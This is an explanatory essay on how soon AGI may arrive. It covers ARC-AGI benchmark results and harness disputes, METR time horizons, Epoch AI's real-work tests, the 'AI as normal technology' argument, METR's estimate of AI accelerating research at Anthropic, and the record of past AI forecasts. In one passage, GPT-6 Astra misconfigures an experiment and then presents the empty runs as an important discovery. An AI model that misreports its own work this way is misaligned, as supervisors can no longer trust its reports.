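The winning entry in the 2025 ARC Prize contest solved 24.03% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and the 2026 winner solved 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Contestants write their programs specifically for these puzzles, so some of the improvement may reflect their own ingenuity.

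ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, is harder to prepare for because it puts systems into small game worlds without explaining the rules or the goal, and they have to discover both by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet responded that progress was twice as fast as expected and brought forward his estimate of when AGI was likely.

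OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize got the same score with a harness from OpenAI, but 62.7% with its own standard harness. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the discrepancy came from the harness. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness already lets a model carry forward notes that it selects, and the run with that harness cost $26,000.

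The lower score is a better measure of how well the model itself handles novelty, because the engineers who wrote OpenAI's harness may have supplied part of the solution. An employer would not care where the ability came from, provided that the same harness also worked for other tasks. Even the lower score is eight times Sol's.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but no proof of AGI, and expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. Game worlds have a fixed set of controls, and the program can detect when the player has won. Chollet's argument is therefore much weaker for problems of this kind, but it still has some force for unfamiliar situations in which nobody can say exactly what would count as a solution.

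### A model of the world

A world model is an internal representation of how things work that lets a person or machine predict what would happen if they acted differently. Someone who has never dropped a particular vase still knows what would happen if they did. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argued in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that such models are essential to intelligence, and that machines should learn them largely by watching the world. He argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours because years of watching objects move have already taught them most of what they need. Text contains little of this knowledge because people rarely write it down.

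Doubt that language models have world models is still common. *World Models (2026)*, a survey of the research, states that language models generally lack a lasting representation of the state of the world, reason poorly about causes and struggle with long plans. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different, which language models can often do. In the Daily Nous discussion, Ali Hasan objected that this ignores John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Such a person might correctly answer a question about what would happen if a vase were dropped.

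GPT-6 Astra is better evidence than either thought experiment. ARC Prize found that it wrote down a compact symbolic model of each game as it played. In one game, it recorded the current level, the orientation of a central hub and the lengths of the moving parts, and worked out exactly what each control did. Marcus had argued for almost a decade, often in the face of hostility, that AI needed such explicit models, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see OpenAI's system build them.

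Marcus may well have been right about what was missing. But this does not support a late date for AGI, because OpenAI, which critics thought was on the wrong path, supplied the missing part within a few years. It is also unclear whether OpenAI needed a new method to do this, since, as Marcus complains, outsiders know little about how Astra works.

LeCun's argument was mainly about the physical world, which is poorly represented by a game on a grid where every move has an exact result. Astra's success weakens the claim that language models cannot build world models at all, but it does not show how well they understand liquids, cloth or a crowded pavement. That understanding would matter a great deal for a robot doing plumbing but much less for AGI, which has to match people at cognitive tasks.

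### Learning on the job

A new employee is often not very useful in the first week but indispensable after a year. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that language models cannot improve in this way, because a model that has finished training does not change through use. Patel compares working with one to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get a single attempt. After every mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes instructions for the next, but nobody would learn to play from the instructions alone, however good they became.

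A model can learn a good deal within a single task. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and used notes to carry what it had learned from one step to the next. Companies also release new models every few months and can train them on their predecessors' failures. Notes might be enough for a job that consists mostly of facts and procedures, but they are less likely to capture an editor's sense of what a magazine would publish, which the editor may be unable to put into words.

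Most tests cannot settle this question because they deliberately leave out the advantage of experience. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained to be fair to both people and machines, and that a two-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. A person who knew the project well might need much less time. A model could therefore match the new hire on every such task and still fall behind once the new hire had learned the project.

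*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) provides some evidence that the problem is real. The research organisation Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model included far too much information, whereas one of Epoch's designers produced a clean, simple chart. One graphic is only an anecdote, and the models of 2027 may do better. But nothing here refutes Patel's argument, and a proper test would have to follow a model through months of the same job.

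### Test scores and real work

The remaining doubt is about benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which companies compare models. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) called it "fundamentally flawed" to use them to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

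METR's time horizon is the most influential benchmark result in debates about AGI. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then tests an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the system's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

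A model's time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that by November 2026 it was up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, in the autumn of 2028. Many people who expect AGI soon have something like this calculation in mind.

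Some of the early progress in the time-horizon trend is less impressive than it seems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This hardly affects the recent part of the trend, because the best models passed 30 minutes long ago, and above that point difficulty rises steadily with task length.

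A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are cleaner than most work. METR warns that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons implied by benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the implied horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from general scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but even a much smaller gap would put the year-long task well after 2028.

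Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap by giving models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grading the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the best models met 65% of these requirements on average. In November Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the full standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points less than Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

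The failures were often errors of judgement. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented this as an important discovery about the models' abilities. A junior researcher might make the same mistake once, but a supervisor who had to check every report for such errors would save little time by delegating the work.

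Epoch's finding is also a little harsher on the models than it sounds. Hong and colleagues say they removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master, it could keep finding that they fail everything in the test while it automates more of its work.

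In most of these results, AI has improved fastest where software can check the answer. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success, and proofs and programs easily provide one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up similarly. METR's November tests included some work that needs judgement. When models designed new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

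In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick describes having Fable 5.2 turn a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into a website. The model did what Mollick thought would have taken people months, with no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a children's game. Each problem took minutes to fix once Mollick had pointed it out, but the model had not identified any of them itself. Mollick concluded that Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI, in the limited sense of matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer.

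If progress depended entirely on automatic checking, present methods might stall well short of AGI. The best evidence that it doesn't comes from the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI automated 2.5% of projects when the index was released in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, partly because of a better harness. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% that November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

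No program can tell whether a client would like an animation, so a sixteenfold increase in thirteen months is hard to explain if AI improves only at work that software can grade. Doubt about benchmarks is still justified, because models that prove famous theorems fail most of these freelance projects. But the increase means that sceptics can no longer treat the gap between performance on tests and on paid work as fixed. However, freelance projects come with a written brief and a clear end, which many jobs lack.

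## Would more capable AI change the world quickly?

Someone can accept that AI proves famous theorems and does a growing share of freelance work, and still doubt that it will transform society within a few years. Some who hold this view think AI will not speed up its own development much. Others think hospitals, companies and governments will take decades to make full use of AI, however capable it becomes.

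### Doubts about speed and scale

Such sceptics reject the view, described by the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, dramatically speeding up progress and soon producing superintelligence. On this view, superintelligence will then transform the world almost at once, perhaps by achieving a century of technological progress in a decade.

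Williams leans towards "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics doubt this sequence of events but accept that AI is improving rapidly. They do not dismiss today's models as fancy autocomplete or assume that machines could never do what brains do. Cal Newport (2026) goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or even whether it is possible, and dismisses the idea of models programming better versions of themselves as a trope from the 1960s. But the idea's age does not make it wrong, and AI already helps to build its successors, so the dispute is now about how much it helps.

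Williams's most general reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Suppose someone gives the whole sequence a 1% chance, then sees evidence twenty times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. This person has taken the evidence seriously but still thinks the claim is probably false.

The argument's weak point is its starting figure of 1%. Nearly everyone who has predicted that the world was about to change completely has been wrong, which supports a low figure. But no earlier technology could do most human work, so past cases can't show how often such a technology changes the world quickly. The argument is also weaker against near-term AGI than against the whole sequence, because AGI could arrive by 2031 without any explosion of progress or growth.

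Williams thinks that even the best sceptical arguments show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly, that superintelligence will be less powerful and more uneven, and that society will change more gradually, not that these things won't happen. Williams adds that none of the arguments is conclusive, so a responsible sceptic must allow that the other side may be right. A government that expects AI to take over most office work in thirty years instead of three has more time to prepare, but it still has to decide how to tax and educate a country in which few people do office work.

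### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for gradual change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, as both optimists and pessimists often do.

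Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the path from invention to social change into four stages, with examples from software. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an editor that helps people write code. Early adopters use the product for new things, such as making simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations adapt, for instance by expecting software tailored to each user.

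Ruth, the invented hospital manager, can expect delays at every stage. Before a model that writes good discharge letters can become a product, somebody has to connect it to patients' records and decide what it should do when a record is incomplete. Good test scores do not prove that the product will be useful. Once it is on sale, the hospital needs a budget for it, the doctors need to trust it, and the lawyers need to know who is responsible for a mistake. Even then, writing the letter faster saves little time if the patient still has to wait until morning for the pharmacist. To get most of the benefit, Ruth would have to change the pharmacists' hours, which means negotiating new contracts.

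Factories went through something similar with electricity. At first, many owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous or costly, institutions and regulations can delay the use of AI for decades after it becomes technically possible.

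Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this position as models have improved. In May 2025 they argued that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts, so AGI is "not a milestone". In May 2026 they questioned whether the risks of AI require extraordinary government intervention, and urged people not to skip the hard work of ordinary governance. In July Narayanan gave a keynote called "What will be left for us to work on?" at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They are also expanding the original essay into a book, which they plan to publish in 2027, according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

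Their argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and power stations, and weaker for work that people already do remotely. A company does not redesign itself to hire an accountant, and an AI that could read the same emails and use the same programs might fit in as easily. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones that adapt slowly.

AI companies are an even clearer exception to slow adoption. They can use a new model on the day it is ready, their staff know how it works, and no regulator has to approve its use in writing code. Slow adoption in hospitals would therefore do little to stop AI from speeding up AI research.

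### How AI could speed up its own development

A company can improve its models by training them with more computing power, or by finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. To find a better method, a researcher comes up with an idea, codes it, tests it on a small model and studies the result. If the idea works, it goes into the next large training run. AI can help with many of these tasks, and a better model can help more. The next improvement may therefore come sooner and produce a still better model, a process called recursive self-improvement.

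Progress does not have to accelerate when AI speeds up research, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each improvement doubles the speed of research. If each one needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. On paper, an endless series of such improvements would take only four years. But if each improvement needs three times as much research as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the third takes more than two years. The same doubling of research speed can therefore lead to an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

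Sceptics have some historical evidence for the slowdown. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years across a wide range of fields. At that rate, research effort must double every 13 years to keep progress steady. AI could supply the extra effort, but some of it would only make up for the growing difficulty of research.

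Computing power is another constraint. Experiments need the same scarce chips that companies use to train models and serve customers, so a company could run a million copies of an AI researcher and still lack the chips to test their ideas. Some experiments are also slow because they require weeks of training before anyone knows the result. AI is also still bad at some parts of research, such as noticing that a surprising result comes from a faulty experiment. Fisher and Severini report the economist Daron Acemoglu's related concern that where nobody has good information about what counts as success, AI mostly learns to copy what people already do.

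The work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster a whole project can go. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster but leaves the rest unchanged. The first 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never go more than five times faster. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the total speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

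This calculation assumes that the slow part stays the same size, which may be too pessimistic. Researchers who could think and write code a hundred times faster might plan experiments carefully enough to need fewer of them. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) uses a model that allows for this. Research labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in the model, and the speed of progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power. If labour becomes four times as fast and computing power stays the same, methods improve twice as fast.

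When researchers work ten times faster, research speeds up about 3.6 times under the fixed 80% model and 3.2 times under the square-root model. When they work a hundred times faster, the speedups are 4.8 and 10, and at a thousand times they are 5 and 32. Evidence from a company whose researchers work ten times faster can therefore fit both models, although only the fixed 80% model limits how far additional AI labour could speed up research.

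### The evidence from Anthropic

The best evidence about actual acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

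METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence for this was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The estimate depends a good deal on the method used.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
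| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the index includes all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent improvement look larger than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the comparison with them is misleading.

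Faster progress does not by itself mean that AI is doing the research. In April 2026, Epoch AI found an acceleration and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Human researchers could have developed these models without help from AI. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably also contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the rate of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

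Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than usual. That judgement is easier to trust because METR does not seem to have found what it expected. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

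The assessment does not describe an AI that improves itself without people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The figures come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so if scores on the index rise twice as fast, models' usefulness as employees is not necessarily growing at the same pace.

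Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working for the overall pace of progress to double. Cotra assumes that better methods and more computing power each supplied half of past progress, and that computing power keeps growing as before. Methods would then have to improve three times as fast, which takes nine times as much labour under the square-root rule. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easier ideas are already gone. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

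Cotra argues that this could compound extremely quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a sceptic can use the same figures. If they are right, a tenfold increase in research labour has only doubled progress, as one would expect if computing power and harder ideas were serious constraints. Who is right depends on how much tighter those constraints become. Ben Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

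Outside AI companies, AI has so far had only small effects on total output and employment. Even a very useful technology can have small effects on the whole economy. For example, if AI cuts the cost of some tasks by a fifth, and those tasks make up 5% of the economy, the direct gain is about 1% of output. Spread over several years, that gain is hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations.

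Narayanan and Kapoor's argument predicts this contrast between rapid progress in the laboratory and slow change elsewhere, but so does the view that AI companies will automate their own research before other work. The small effects so far count against predictions of mass unemployment by 2026, but they do not show what will happen by 2031. It would be more informative to know whether ordinary companies are adopting each new generation of models sooner than the last.

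### Is this really a dispute about history?

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society are mostly philosophical. They think people differ less about AI itself than about how technology and history work. Each side, they say, has to answer three questions, openly or not: whether a machine can be intelligent and anyone could tell, how far ahead people can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress accelerates, continues steadily or slows down.

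Predictions of both runaway growth and levelling off can go badly wrong. The historian Henry Adams saw that coal extraction had repeatedly doubled, extended the pattern to human thought, and predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, thinks that growth usually follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population, though he did not consider this a scientific forecast. In the United States the figure is now about 92%.

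Exponential curves and S-curves are hard to tell apart early on. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is still 99% as fast as it would be with no ceiling, and few measurements are precise enough to detect the difference. Someone who looks only at the early data must therefore assume where the ceiling is, and may well base that assumption on a general view of history.

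But Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that anyone who thinks AGI is on the horizon must assume that technology will continue to progress exponentially. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 only needs recent trends to last a few more years. A machine also doesn't have to be recognisably intelligent to transform society. Fisher and Severini examined the arguments people published to defend their views, but did not test what had led those people to hold them.

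Data could settle parts of each question. Researchers can measure what a machine does, though not whether this counts as real intelligence. They can compare old forecasts with what happened and see how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead. They can also check whether AI research continues to accelerate when computing power does not. If it does, that would be strong evidence against the view that ideas are becoming too hard to find.

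A small study suggests that such evidence could reduce disagreement. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. The median answer was 20% among the specialists and 8% among the superforecasters. When they were asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Most of the gap disappeared, almost entirely because the superforecasters raised their estimates.

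The specialists and superforecasters remained much further apart about AI's effects on society. Respondents estimated the probability of extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or a doubling of the world's energy consumption in a single year. For every event, the specialists' median estimate was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed AI progress was three or even ten times as fast, but the gap did not close.

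These medians are fragile because the survey had only 18 participants, but it supports a narrower version of Fisher and Severini's thesis. People who disagree about whether AI will accelerate can name a result that would bring their views closer together, and AI companies may produce that result within a few years. Even when they assume extreme acceleration, they still disagree about its effects on society. The superforecasters pointed to physical and technical barriers and to human intervention, which are empirical claims that could turn out to be false. Nobody has yet seen a society respond to AI that improves ten times as fast, so forecasters have to reason from electricity, the internet and other technologies that may not be much like it.

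## Whose forecasts have been right so far?

Many older forecasts about AI can now be checked, though forecasts about 2031 cannot. From the 1950s to the 2010s, the best-known mistakes came from people who expected too much. Since 2021 most forecasters have underestimated AI, at least its test scores, while the heads of AI companies have kept announcing things too early.

### Early predictions and AI winters

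In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He had helped to write a program that proved theorems in logic, so his optimism had some basis. A few years later another founder, Marvin Minsky, forecast that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes both forecasts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021).

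But most early programs succeeded only on toy problems, which *A brief history of AI* (2021) explains they solved by combining simple steps. This approach fails as problems grow. If a program has ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans, which a computer can search, but a hundred billion billion twenty-step plans, which are too many to search.

Governments noticed that results fell short of the promises. The ALPAC report in the United States (1966) and the Lighthill report in Britain (1973) were pessimistic about the field's prospects, and funding collapsed. Between the two reports, Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simplest neural networks, those with a single layer, cannot even detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can, but the result still discouraged funders.

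An "AI winter" is a period in which the field loses funding and reputation. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) dates the first to 1974–1980 and the second to 1987–1993. The second began when ordinary desktop computers displaced the specialised machines that ran expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Mitchell finished a PhD in 1990 and remembers being advised to leave "artificial intelligence" off job applications. The winters are weaker evidence that AI is difficult than they seem, because funding cuts slow research. Someone who predicted in 1973 that little would happen by 1980 may have been right partly because the British government shared that view and cut funding.

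The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus predicted much of this. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he described a recurrent pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), he found signs of stagnation in translation, game playing, pattern recognition and problem solving. He thought people rely on cues at the fringes of consciousness, and that nobody can write these cues down as rules for a computer.

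Dreyfus was right that the optimists' dates were too early, and partly right about why, but he underestimated how far computers could get. A chess program beat him in 1967, and computers now do well in all four areas. The programs that succeeded at translation and pattern recognition, though, learned from examples instead of following rules that people had written. His argument therefore worked against programs built on hand-written rules, but not against machine intelligence in general.

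In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common kind put it 15 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to sound important, though the forecaster may have retired by the time anyone can check. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but Katja Grace later traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

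In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a page on a small website that grades public predictions, counts this as a miss, and hospitals still train radiologists. Hinton was a leading expert on neural networks, but the forecast also depended on how hospitals work. Radiologists also advise on which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with surgeons and take responsibility for mistakes, so they would still have plenty to do even if a program read every scan perfectly.

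A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate of how much doubt this history justifies. If something has failed to happen for *n* years, and you begin with no view about how likely it is in any one year, the chance that it happens within the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). Researchers have pursued human-level AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, about 70 years ago, so the chance for the next five years is 5/76, or about 7%. This estimate ignores everything known about current AI, including its ability to prove famous theorems, so a sensible forecaster would start near 7% and then adjust.

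### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most thorough test of modern forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the institute's full report lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

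Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, explains its four stages in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged these teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants gave their reasons throughout and could win money for accuracy and for good arguments. The arguments hardly changed either group's forecasts.

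By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Four of the questions were about AI's abilities, and AI did better on all four than most participants had expected. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

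| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters scored (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95, and the experts scored (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84. Both groups did badly, and their scores were close.

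The experts look better on another measure, because they gave the actual outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. By Bayes' theorem, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts nearly four times as much, judging by this question alone. But one surprise is weak evidence, since events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 2.3% chance still happen about once in 43 times. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, though they are not independent, because the same improvement in language models led to all of them.

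Participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. General scepticism about new technology therefore cannot explain why the same people underestimated AI.

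Experts in both fields expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Perhaps experts tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, and AI happened to be a field that sped up.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but even the median showed no sign of beating the trend. The choice of questions partly explains this, because many concerned rare disasters that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. These results do not show that extending a trend is enough to predict when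 AGI will arrive.

Accuracy on these questions also didn't show who was right about the long run, because its correlations with participants' estimates of risks such as extinction by 2100 were all close to zero. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, add that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody can check their accuracy for a long time. If so, sceptics should be as prone to this as believers. However, these results are about the danger from AI, not when AGI will arrive.

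The tournament included a question about AGI, but it is still open. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and AI experts gave a 9% chance. According to Hadshar's figures, only five AI experts answered.

### Other forecasts of AI progress

Some earlier forecasts of AI progress had also been too cautious. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, started a contest to predict scores on benchmarks, including MATH. Sarma and colleagues report that the actual scores were at the far high end of what participants thought possible, and that professional superforecasters underestimated them the most. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts surveyed by AI Impacts in mid-2022, a few months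 before ChatGPT came out, expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay.

Not every comparison suggests that researchers underestimated AI progress. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the 352 researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, who predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, had got the overall pace "just right". By 2023, AI could write school essays but still could not fold laundry or beat people at the video game Angry Birds.

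The answer also depends on what forecasters have to predict. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 questions that Metaculus users had answered. The users underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, they showed no bias either way. Prieto doubts that some of the measures other than benchmarks are very informative about AI. One, for example, tracked the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

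Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. They were far more bullish than most people, so they might be expected to overestimate progress.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
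| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
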